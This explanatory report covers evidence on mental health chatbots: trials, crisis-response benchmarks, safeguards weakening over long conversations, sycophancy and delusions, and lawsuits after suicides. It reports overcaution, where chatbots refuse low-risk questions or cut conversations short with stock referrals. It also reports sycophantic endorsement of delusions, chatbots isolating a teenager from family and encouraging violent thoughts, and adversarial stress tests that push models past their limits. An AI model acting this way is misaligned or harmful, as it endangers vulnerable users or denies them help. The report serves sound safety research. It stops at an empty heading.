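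### The 16% figure and what a regulator would ask for

A systematic review by Hua and colleagues, published in *World Psychiatry* in 2025, covered 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024. Of these studies, which included older scripted chatbots, 47% tested clinical efficacy. Among studies of chatbots built on large language models, only 16% did. People who argue that AI therapy is untested often cite the 16% as if it applied to all the studies.

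The review also ended before any of the trials described here came out, so the figure is out of date. It doesn't measure how many products have evidence behind them, since one company might run five trials of the same app while a hundred other apps have none.

In the United States, software that a company markets as a treatment for a disorder is generally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A company with a new type of device has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for a stated use. If the device closely resembles one already on the market, the company can instead show that the two are substantially equivalent. A company that markets an app only as a way to reduce everyday stress or improve well-being can usually avoid this review, even if many of the app's users are depressed.

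The FDA does not require one particular kind of trial. In 2024 it cleared Rejoyn, a depression app that delivers scripted lessons and exercises and is not a chatbot, after a trial that compared it with a sham app. A sham app avoids the main weakness of a waiting list, because both groups have something to do and a reason to hope. The FDA had not yet authorised any mental health device that uses generative AI when its advisers met to discuss them in November 2025.

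A convincing application for a product like Therabot would probably need a larger trial with that kind of control group, a defined group of patients, months of follow-up and a systematic count of harms. The company would also have to specify who will monitor the conversations once the product is on sale. If the trial depended on staff who read every reply, the company would need to keep paying them or show that patients are safe without them. A pill stays the same after approval, but a company may want to replace its language model within months, and it would need a way to show that the new version still works.

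## How chatbots respond to suicidal and distressed users

Several of the therapy trials excluded people at serious risk of suicide, so the evidence on how chatbots respond to them comes mostly from tests with simulated users. Two such tests from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other.

In September, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading models scored above 95 out of 100 for handling risk. In October, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from the company Scale AI, reported a worse result. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model recognised a crisis, it missed at least one recommended step for getting the user help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) summarised this as a finding that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". That is too strong, because in most of the conversations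 with a missed step, the model still directed the user to a helpline, an emergency service or other human help.

### K-Bench: does the model find out how much danger there is?

Vowels and colleagues built 200 test cases from accounts by people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, partner violence or substance misuse. They varied details such as how openly the person talks and whom they can turn to, and 160 of the cases involve at least one of these dangers. GPT-4o played the patient and revealed any danger gradually over up to 20 turns. The team tested 33 models on all the cases, using different hidden instructions and reasoning settings for a total of 125 configurations.

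GPT-4o also graded the conversations, and there was no pass mark. On most items a model could earn full credit, half credit or none. The combined-risk score covers clinical judgement (whether the model recognised the danger and interpreted it sensibly) and risk exploration (whether it asked about things like urgency, past attempts and sources of support). Judgement scores averaged 99.8, so they hardly distinguish the models. Exploration scores averaged 79.9, and the best configuration reached 93.1. Since the combined score is close to the mean of the two, a combined score of 95 corresponds to an exploration score of roughly 90.

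Some conversations hit the 20-turn limit before the model reached the referral step. The grader marked that step as not applicable, and the missing referral didn't lower the score.

Six clinicians checked GPT-4o's grading by rating 151 conversations, with at least three clinicians on each. GPT-4o matched their consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. These figures include items that nearly every model passes, on which agreement is easy. Agreement was lower on the severity of suicide risk, where GPT-4o matched the consensus 77.5% of the time and pairs of clinicians agreed 65.7% of the time. Kivira Health, where one of the two lead researchers is chief technology officer, paid for the test platform.

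### DistressBench: does the last reply contain the right help?

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 short conversations for DistressBench. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. The user's messages are fixed, so they don't change in response to the model's replies.

Each conversation has its own list of about ten things that a good reply should do, such as naming 988, the American crisis line that people can call or text. A Gemini model drafted most of the lists, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items, added many more and gave each item a weight. A model being tested gets no credit for partly meeting an item, and only its last reply is scored.

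Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the replies by majority vote. Rein and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of three clinicians on 75 of the conversations. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73 between the graders and the clinicians, and 0.64 among the clinicians. A second panel of three other models was stricter but ranked the tested models almost identically.

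The best of the 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted items, and the median model met 71.4%. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% on giving the specified resources and 46.0% on suggesting steps to calm the person down.

The researchers then examined 200 of the conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but missed a resource item.

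| What the model offered | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, at any point | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the last reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, at any point | 77.0% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

If the sample is representative, models offered no way to get human help in about 2% (5.5% of 35.3%) of the conversations where they recognised a crisis. This figure is rough because a language model did most of the coding, and one of the researchers independently checked only 20 of the 200 conversations.

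### How much of the gap comes from the criteria

Differences between the models don't explain the gap, because both benchmarks tested several of the same models. The K-Bench ranges below cover the different reasoning settings and include only runs with basic instructions to be a helpful assistant, which is also how DistressBench instructed the models.

| Model | K-Bench, combined risk | DistressBench |
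|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93–95 | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94–95 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92–94 | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93–96 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 41 |

The tests broadly agree on which models are weaker. The main exception is Claude Fable 5, which returned an empty reply in 7.5% of its DistressBench attempts and scored 75 on the rest.

K-Bench and DistressBench differ mainly in what they count as a good reply. Suppose a user writes that they can't see the point of going on, and the model answers only by asking whether they are thinking of suicide. A therapist might well ask the same. K-Bench would probably reward the question, because it explores the risk and the conversation continues. In DistressBench, the conversation might end there, and the reply would then lose marks for leaving out the crisis line and the calming steps.

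DistressBench also gives no credit for help that a model offered earlier in a conversation. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample of 200, the model had suggested a way to get human help but didn't repeat it in its last reply.

The headline figures also measure different things, since 95 is an average over many items and 35.3% is the share of conversations with at least one miss. If a reply needs three steps and a model includes each one independently 90% of the time, the model will miss at least one step in about 27% of conversations (1 − 0.9³).

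The failure rate is 35% when a chatbot must take every specified step, but about 2% when any route to human help is enough. This difference in standards accounts for most of the apparent contradiction about referral, though we can't say exactly how much because nobody has graded the same conversations by both.

The models' referrals may still be weak. Rein and colleagues cite a third test, VERA-MH, in which none of ten general-purpose models scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. A vague suggestion to talk to someone may do little for a person who has already made a suicide plan.

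A high DistressBench score doesn't necessarily mean better care. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the median model, and a longer reply has more chances to include each item being scored. After a statistical adjustment for length, the model fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may overcorrect, because helpful details take up space, but someone in acute distress may not read 747 words.

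### Indirect signs of danger

In May 2026, mpathic released a test based on 300 role plays that 50 licensed clinicians had designed, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, the six models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but did worse when the signs were subtle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. The models did worse in a separate test on eating disorders, where a user might describe extreme dieting as discipline or fitness. GeekWire reports that replies consistently fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate, similar to the DistressBench result. AI companies pay mpathic to help improve their models, so it has an interest both in finding problems and in keeping its clients happy.

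*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) found large differences between models. The study took about 2,000 messages from public collections of mental health text, including counselling transcripts and support forums, and sent each one to five models three times. GPT-4o mini graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5.

| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
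|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | under 1.2% |

About 60% of the messages described no crisis, which makes the overall rates look low. The grader came within one point of the experts' ratings 84% of the time, while the two experts came within one point of each other 95% of the time. Still, the tenfold difference between Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 nano is probably too large to be a grading error. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the table is a poor guide to later models.

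The models were most likely to fail when a user asked for dangerous information without giving a reason. They sometimes answered factually even though they could classify the same message as a sign of crisis. Grok 4 Fast often gave a short warning followed by the dangerous information. A filter that only checks for a warning or a helpline number would let such a reply through.

Developers can't rely on better instructions to fix this. In K-Bench, instructions to act as a warm source of emotional support raised a small IBM model's risk score from 52 to 70 but lowered one Nvidia model's score by 6 points. The average gain across all matched comparisons was only 0.1 points. More reasoning before each reply didn't help on average either.

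### The same question asked 100 times

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, repeatedly asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide. The companies have since replaced those models, so the results are out of date. In *Beyond Simulations*, published in January 2026, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues put each of the same questions 100 times to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Ash, a purpose-built support chatbot from Slingshot AI. Four of the six researchers work at Slingshot AI. Clinicians had rated the risk of each question, from requests for statistics to requests that could help someone end their life. The table shows how often each model answered directly, as judged by GPT-4o.

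| Risk of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89% | 93% | 92% | 27% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The GPT models were consistent at the extremes, apart from GPT-5.1, whose 14% rate of direct answers came almost entirely from one question. It answered that question directly 81 times out of 100, so two people who asked it could get opposite responses. The averages for the middle groups are harder to interpret, because a rate of 56% could mean that GPT-5.2 answered about half of the questions every time and the rest never, or that it answered each question about half of the time.

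A direct answer is sometimes appropriate. For example, the medium-risk group includes a person who mentions having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, which a chatbot should give.

Newer versions weren't reliably more careful. GPT-5 answered high-risk questions directly 34% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5.1 and 56% for GPT-5.2.

DistressBench, which ran each model three times, provides some newer evidence on consistency. No model's overall score varied by more than 1.3 percentage points, although the models rarely produced exactly the same text twice. Even with a stable average, a user could still get an unusually bad reply.

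### When a referral gets in the way

Ash's results show that caution can keep a chatbot from directly answering low-risk questions. The chatbot directly answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions, such as which American state has the highest suicide rate, and only 27% of the low-risk ones, which include a question from someone who wants to help a friend who may be suicidal.

A referral can also end a conversation that the person needed. GPT-4o mini often told people who disclosed suicidal thoughts that it couldn't provide the help they needed, and suggested a mental health professional. Arnaiz-Rodriguez warns that a stock reply like this may discourage people from seeking help again. That is plausible, since raising the subject may have been hard for them, but the study didn't test it.

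Safety filters can make the problem worse by blocking the reply. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5's empty replies were most common when users were becoming more agitated (34%) and rare when they were planning suicide (0.8%). The filter seems to have reacted more to agitation than to suicide risk. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and Claude app users may not encounter it. The rate of empty replies fell to 1.7% with Claude Fable 5.1.

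None of these studies measured whether referral helps, for example by checking whether people contacted the helpline or were safer a week later. The best argument for referral is that people can do things a chatbot usually can't. Vowels and colleagues point out that a general-purpose chatbot typically can't verify where someone is, contact local services or confirm that help arrived. This is a strong reason to refer someone in immediate danger, but a weaker one to repeat a phone number to someone who mentions a suicide attempt from ten years ago and wants to talk about today.

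The clinicians behind DistressBench may sometimes have required too much of a reply. Rein and colleagues showed models their own replies next to better-scoring ones and asked which was the better message to send. Where the original reply had left out a specified resource, 39% of the models' explanations included a defence of the omission. Models tend to prefer their own writing, so this is weak evidence that the omissions were right, and the researchers leave the question to clinicians.

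Chatbots may be able to offer help without ending the conversation. When Ash's safety software detects a risk of suicide, it displays a banner with crisis resources, and the chatbot can keep talking. A trial could randomly assign users to a banner, a referral within the reply, or an offer to help them plan what to say to a crisis counsellor, and count how many in each group contacted someone. Everyone would get a referral, so the trial would avoid the main ethical objection to experiments with people at risk.

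### Do simulated users predict real conversations?

Stamatis and colleagues compared test results with 20,000 real conversations with Ash from September and December 2025. A language model flagged 800 of them as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's safety software had already caught 456 of these, and psychologists reviewed nearly all the rest. They found 80 conversations with a real risk. Ash had given crisis resources in its replies in 77 of them, and the three in which it had not involved self-harm but not suicide.

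The researchers report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800 conversations. But the psychologists judged that 264 of those conversations involved no risk, and excluding them raises the rate to about 0.6% (3 out of 536). The researchers acknowledge that even this may be too low, because nobody reviewed the conversations that the language model hadn't flagged.

One of the three failures may have been minor. Ash gave no helpline number, but it talked the user through an urge to self-harm, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away.

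The two parts of Stamatis and colleagues' study measured different things, so they don't really support its conclusion that prepared tests made the mental health app Ash look much less safe than it was in real use. The tests counted direct answers and harmful content from Ash's language model alone. The review of real conversations counted missing crisis resources, and covered the model together with its safety software. The review was also limited to Ash users, who had chosen a mental health app and agreed to share their conversations, so it can't show how ChatGPT responds to people who start with a homework question and end up talking about suicide.

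Prepared tests give conflicting results. GPT-5.1 responded safely to every request in one set of plainly dangerous prompts, but gave harmful responses to 44% of the suicide and self-harm prompts in another. The 44% may be imprecise because almost all the GPT counts for that set are multiples of ten. That would be very unlikely in 1,000 separate runs, so the researchers may have used fewer.

Evidence that simulated patients resemble real people in crisis is limited. Vowels and colleagues compared conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient with 50 real conversations between people and a support chatbot, and found that the language was similar. But none of the real conversations involved people at risk, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o can play someone who is suicidal. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, tests with simulated patients did not predict the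 failures that the researchers saw with real people.

Real users also do things that test designers may not think of. One Ash user explained a code they had invented, in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. The safety software missed later messages written in this code, but Ash's language model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. A chatbot whose context window no longer contained the explanation would probably have missed them too.

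Companies that run chatbots could learn more by having outside clinicians read a random sample of real conversations, including ones that no software had flagged. The sample would need to be large, because most conversations have nothing to do with suicide. If 1% involve a risk of suicide, clinicians would have to read 10,000 conversations to find about 100.

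## Long conversations: weakening safeguards and reinforced delusions

Many tests of how chatbots respond to users in crisis score one reply or a short exchange. But each new message adds to the text the model works from, so a safeguard that worked in the first reply may not work in the tenth.

The text a chatbot continues from includes its own earlier replies, so one concession can lead to another. Suppose a man with a racing heart asks whether he is having a heart attack, and the chatbot answers that it can't tell and that he should call a doctor. He writes that he is frightened and wants to hear that he'll be all right, so it tells him he is probably fine. An hour later he reminds the chatbot of this and asks it to promise. The model now has a reassuring answer to continue from, and a refusal would contradict it. The developer's hidden instructions also make up a smaller share of the text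 than they did at the start. The chatbot never withdraws its advice to call a doctor, but its replies gradually shift from that advice to reassurance.

### How long limits last under pressure

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, a stress test by Cheng, Kang and colleagues (January 2026), GPT-5.2 played 50 patients in conversations with DeepSeek-chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3, and judged their replies. Each conversation ended after 20 turns or at the first reply that crossed a boundary, for example by guaranteeing that nothing bad would happen or by taking on a therapist's role.

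The models crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations when the patients followed a fixed script, and in 88% when the patients adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of weakness. On average, the models crossed a boundary after 9.21 turns with the scripted patients and 4.64 with the adaptive ones. Both averages exclude conversations in which the model never crossed a boundary.

An average of 9.21 turns doesn't by itself show that safeguards weaken. If a model had a constant 10% chance of crossing a boundary in each reply, it would cross one within 20 turns in about 88% of conversations, after an average of about 7.2 turns. Crossings came somewhat later than that with the fixed script, which suggests that the risk rose as the patients' demands escalated. They came earlier with adaptive patients, so a desperate user may get past a limit within minutes.

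About half of the crossings were absolute reassurances, such as telling someone they would definitely be fine, so the 87% isn't a rate of dangerous replies. Approval of self-harm was much rarer. In one of the more worrying cases, Gemini agreed to nightly, confidential check-ins with a simulated man who had recently stopped drinking, distrusted doctors and wanted the chatbot as his private sponsor.

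*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026), a test from August, used 500 conversations with only three user messages each. The simulated user described a serious illness, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, announced a plan to treat it without a doctor and asked what to take. The user then pursued the same aim in two more messages, worded differently. A reply counted as unsafe if it advanced the plan, for example by confirming a drug or giving a dose, even if it also included a warning.

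| Model | First reply unsafe | Later reply unsafe, after a safe first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.8% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 96.2% |
| All eight | 26.4% | 61.4% |

A test of first replies alone would have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-5.4 Mini, although Gemini almost always gave way later.

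The conversations were short, at three messages each, and safety didn't decline steadily. Across all conversations, 63.0% of second replies were unsafe, compared with 53.1% of third replies. When the first reply was safe, the second was unsafe in about 22% to 80% of cases, depending on how the user worded the question, so wording probably mattered more than length.

GPT-4o graded the replies, slightly more leniently than two physicians did. In a sample of 400 conversations, it judged that 54.7% of those that started safely later became unsafe, while the physicians put the figure at 60.1%. Jamil and Schmitt turned off the models' reasoning where they could and gave them no hidden instructions, so the same models may do better in consumer products.

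### The *Nature Medicine* audit of 810 conversations

Support that suits most people can make a particular illness worse. Enthusiasm for a business idea may help someone who lacks confidence, but it may also encourage a person in a manic episode to spend their savings. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of harm in nine models from 2024 and 2025.

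They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or approve a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and was told to provoke a failure within ten turns. Each model talked to each user three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude models then scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

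Replies to users with psychosis or mania were the most concerning and worsened fastest as the conversation went on. Simulated healthy users with the same aims received less concerning replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. A later Grok model did best in TAF-MED, however, so a model's good result on one kind of risk is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

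A copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tested the model, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. In a separate check, judges were more lenient towards replies from their own model. The ranking is therefore more credible than the size of the gap.

The rise in concerning replies doesn't show that length alone weakens safeguards, because the simulated users were trying to make the models fail. Leading models did well in K-Bench's long conversations, but these conversations mainly tested whether a model could recognise and explore a danger.

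To isolate the effect of a concession, the researchers also took 482 conversations, replaced the first clearly concerning reply in each with a safer one, and continued both versions. Over the next five turns, replies in the safer version scored an average of 0.41 points lower on a ten-point scale, with no clear sign that the effect was fading. This is good evidence that one bad reply makes later ones worse, but the effect is small.

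Replacing the user's message with a calmer one had a much larger effect on the next reply than replacing the chatbot's earlier reply with a safer one. The published statistics imply an effect about four times as large, relative to how much it varied between conversations. The comparison is slightly uneven because the chatbot answered the calmer message directly, whereas another user message came between the safer reply and the next one. Still, what the user has just written seems to matter more than what the chatbot conceded earlier.

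Experts also disagree about which replies are harmful. When 27 doctors rated samples, the correlation between two doctors' ratings was only 0.41, and the correlation between a doctor's ratings and the automated judge's was 0.49.

### Delusions in documented cases

A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader condition that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Journalists began writing about "AI psychosis" when chatbot users developed delusions, but *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, notes that this is not an established diagnosis.

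In one of the best-known cases, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions continued. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 such cases.

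The change usually takes days or weeks, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article in *JMIR Mental Health*. Users may sleep badly, withdraw from other people and focus more and more on the chatbot before anyone notices a delusion.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. The logs contain 391,562 messages, about 20,600 per person, so tests of 3 to 20 turns capture very little of what these people experienced.

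Gemini 3 Flash classified the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' labels almost as well as the researchers' labels matched one another. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

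These figures describe severe cases, not typical use. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that contained no sign of delusions. The study had no comparison group, and flattery is common in ordinary conversations too, so we can't tell whether these users got more of it than others.

Conversations tended to be longer when they contained declarations of romantic interest or claims that the chatbot was sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but they are also more likely to appear in longer conversations because those contain more messages. People who are already attached to a chatbot may also both talk longer and prompt such replies.

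### How often psychiatrists see it

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). For 64% of them, the chatbot had mainly worsened existing symptoms. For 21%, the chatbot was the subject of the delusion. The chatbot rarely set off new symptoms.

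The 0.013% doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot, because nobody knows how many of the 215,712 patients used one. The search also relied on words such as "ChatGPT" in clinicians' notes (*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study), so it would have missed any patient whose doctor never asked about chatbots.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (PsyPost's *AI and mental health*) and found 38 for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role (Moore and colleagues). That is about 0.07%, five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish count included other harms, such as worsened eating disorders and suicidal thoughts (Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots can reinforce delusions and mania*).

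John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he says it never came. This is compatible with the Vanderbilt result, because at a rate of 0.013%, a clinic with 5,000 patients would average fewer than one case in more than three years. People with delusions may also not seek treatment, because they don't think they are ill.

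Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after the release. The researchers point to that model's sycophancy, but the number of chatbot users also grew, and press coverage probably led more doctors to ask about chatbots.

Newer models may be safer. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, tested three versions of ChatGPT with messages that a person with psychosis might write. All three often responded inappropriately, but GPT-5 did better than the free version.

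### How a rational user can reach a false belief

Chandra and colleagues, most of them at MIT, used a simulation to test whether a flattering chatbot could mislead someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives.

Suppose a woman wants to know whether a vaccine is dangerous, and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. In each round she tells the chatbot whether she is worried, and the chance that she says yes matches her current belief. If she thinks danger is 70% likely, she expresses worry 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new reports about the vaccine and tells her about one. The vaccine is safe, so each report has a 40% chance of being alarming, compared with 60% if it were dangerous. She knows these percentages and assumes that the chatbot picks a report at random, but it sometimes picks the one that best supports what she has just said.

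She expresses worry, and the chatbot tells her about an alarming report. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the vaccine is dangerous is now:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

A second alarming report raises her belief to 69%, and a third to 77%.

Her reasoning would be sound if the chatbot had picked the reports at random. But a chatbot that always picks whichever of two reports agrees with her can answer her worry with an alarming one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), because only one of the two has to be alarming. She hears too much bad news and gives it full weight, which makes her more likely to express worry in the next round. Once she thinks danger is more than about 71% likely, over half of the reports she hears will be alarming, although the chatbot never says anything false. If she had leaned the other way early on, the same process would have led her to the truth.

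The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false belief. Half of the users reached that level of certainty when the chatbot always flattered them and could invent reports. Restricting the chatbot to true reports lowered the rate, but even a chatbot that flattered in 10% of its replies misled more users than an impartial one.

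Warning users also helped, because they then estimated how sycophantic the chatbot was and discounted its reports accordingly. But when the chatbot gave only true reports and flattered in at least 20% of its replies, even warned users did worse than with an impartial chatbot, as they found selectively chosen true reports harder to detect than made-up ones.

### Limits of the simulation

The unwarned user is rational only in a narrow sense, because she starts with a false assumption about the chatbot. The result for warned users is therefore more surprising, but their extra risk was sometimes small. Chandra and colleagues chose the percentages arbitrarily but report that other values produce the same general pattern.

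The paper describes its simulated rational user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That is too pessimistic in one way, because the simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, while a real person can ask a pharmacist or stop using it.

The simulated user's belief is also unlike a delusion, which persists despite contrary evidence. If she were 99% sure that the vaccine was dangerous, about a dozen reassuring reports would bring her back to 50%. The model shows how selective agreement could persuade someone of something false, but it doesn't explain why some people then become unable to change their minds, and it leaves out lost sleep, drugs and isolation.

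### Cause, accelerant or coincidence

Chatbots might cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, speed up or worsen an illness that has already begun, or simply attract people who are becoming ill. Different explanations could be true of different people.

Some people were probably becoming ill anyway. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what they are experiencing, and that a chatbot will always produce one. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He started spending most evenings with a chatbot only after he had begun treatment. Delusions also tend to incorporate current technology. Another 28 Vanderbilt patients had delusions about AI, although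 their records contained no evidence that they had used it.

Coincidence alone would produce many cases. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year. Among a billion ChatGPT users, that would be 200,000 people a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it about their new beliefs.

The evidence that chatbots worsen existing illness is stronger. The logs contain many replies that endorse delusional ideas, and the Vanderbilt researchers judged that worsening was the most common pattern. But they relied on doctors' notes and used categories that nobody has clinically validated. Other causes are often present. In the 2026 case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

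Chatbots probably worsen some people's delusions, but there is no good evidence yet on whether they cause psychosis in people who would never otherwise have developed it. Cases like that of Torres suggest that they might make healthy people ill. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman who had never had psychosis before, and 61% of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode. But no one has had psychosis before their first episode, whatever caused it, so neither fact is strong evidence that chatbots were the cause.

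National health records could help distinguish between three explanations for psychosis among chatbot users. If chatbots cause additional cases, more people should develop psychosis over their lifetimes as use spreads. If chatbots only bring it on sooner, first episodes should occur at younger ages, and the yearly number should rise for a while and then fall back. If chatbots attract people who are already becoming ill, none of these measures should change, though more patients would mention chatbots. Researchers would have to allow for other trends, such as changes in drug use.

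Researchers can compare dated chat logs with a patient's medical history to see whether sleeplessness or suspicion began before heavy chatbot use. They can also check the logs to see whether the user or the chatbot first raised the false idea. The University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan a study of this kind (UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). Such a study can establish the order of events, but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

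Researchers could test whether chatbots worsen delusions by running a trial with people in early psychosis who already use them. Everyone would get normal treatment, and half, chosen at random, would also get help to cut down their chatbot use. If delusions faded faster in that half, that would be strong evidence that chatbots had been making the delusions worse. Developers could also learn something about healthy users when they release a new model to a random group of users first, by checking whether signs of delusional thinking become more or less common in that group than among everyone else.

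## Deaths after chatbot use: the lawsuits and what they can prove

Some people have died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Most public information about these deaths comes from families, journalists and court papers. Chat logs are unusually detailed evidence, but even a complete log leaves out what the person did, felt and heard outside the conversations.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT in September 2024 as a study aid, according to a summary of the case by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August.

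The public has seen only parts of the chat log. Adam's parents quoted extracts in their complaint. OpenAI said the extracts needed more context and gave the court the transcripts under seal. The two sides agree that Adam wrote to ChatGPT about suicide and that it sometimes told him to get help, but they disagree about how the rest of the conversations affected him.

The family alleges that ChatGPT became a "suicide coach" and systematically isolated Adam from the people who loved him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In one extract, Adam mentioned feeling close to his brother, and ChatGPT replied that his brother had seen only the side of Adam he chose to show, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything. The family also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that the company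 did not stop the conversations. According to the complaint, the model was GPT-4o.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, Adam told the chatbot he had been having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

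The 100 referrals and the 377 flagged messages could both be accurate counts from the same log. A model can give a helpline number in one reply and discourage someone from confiding in his family in the next, so the number of referrals is little guide to the conversations as a whole. The referrals could even count against OpenAI, because they suggest that the software repeatedly detected the danger and the conversations continued.

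Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter because he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. But ChatGPT could still have contributed, because people already at risk may be the easiest to harm. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Researchers have since found the same weakness in tests of several companies' models.

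### Sophie Rottenberg

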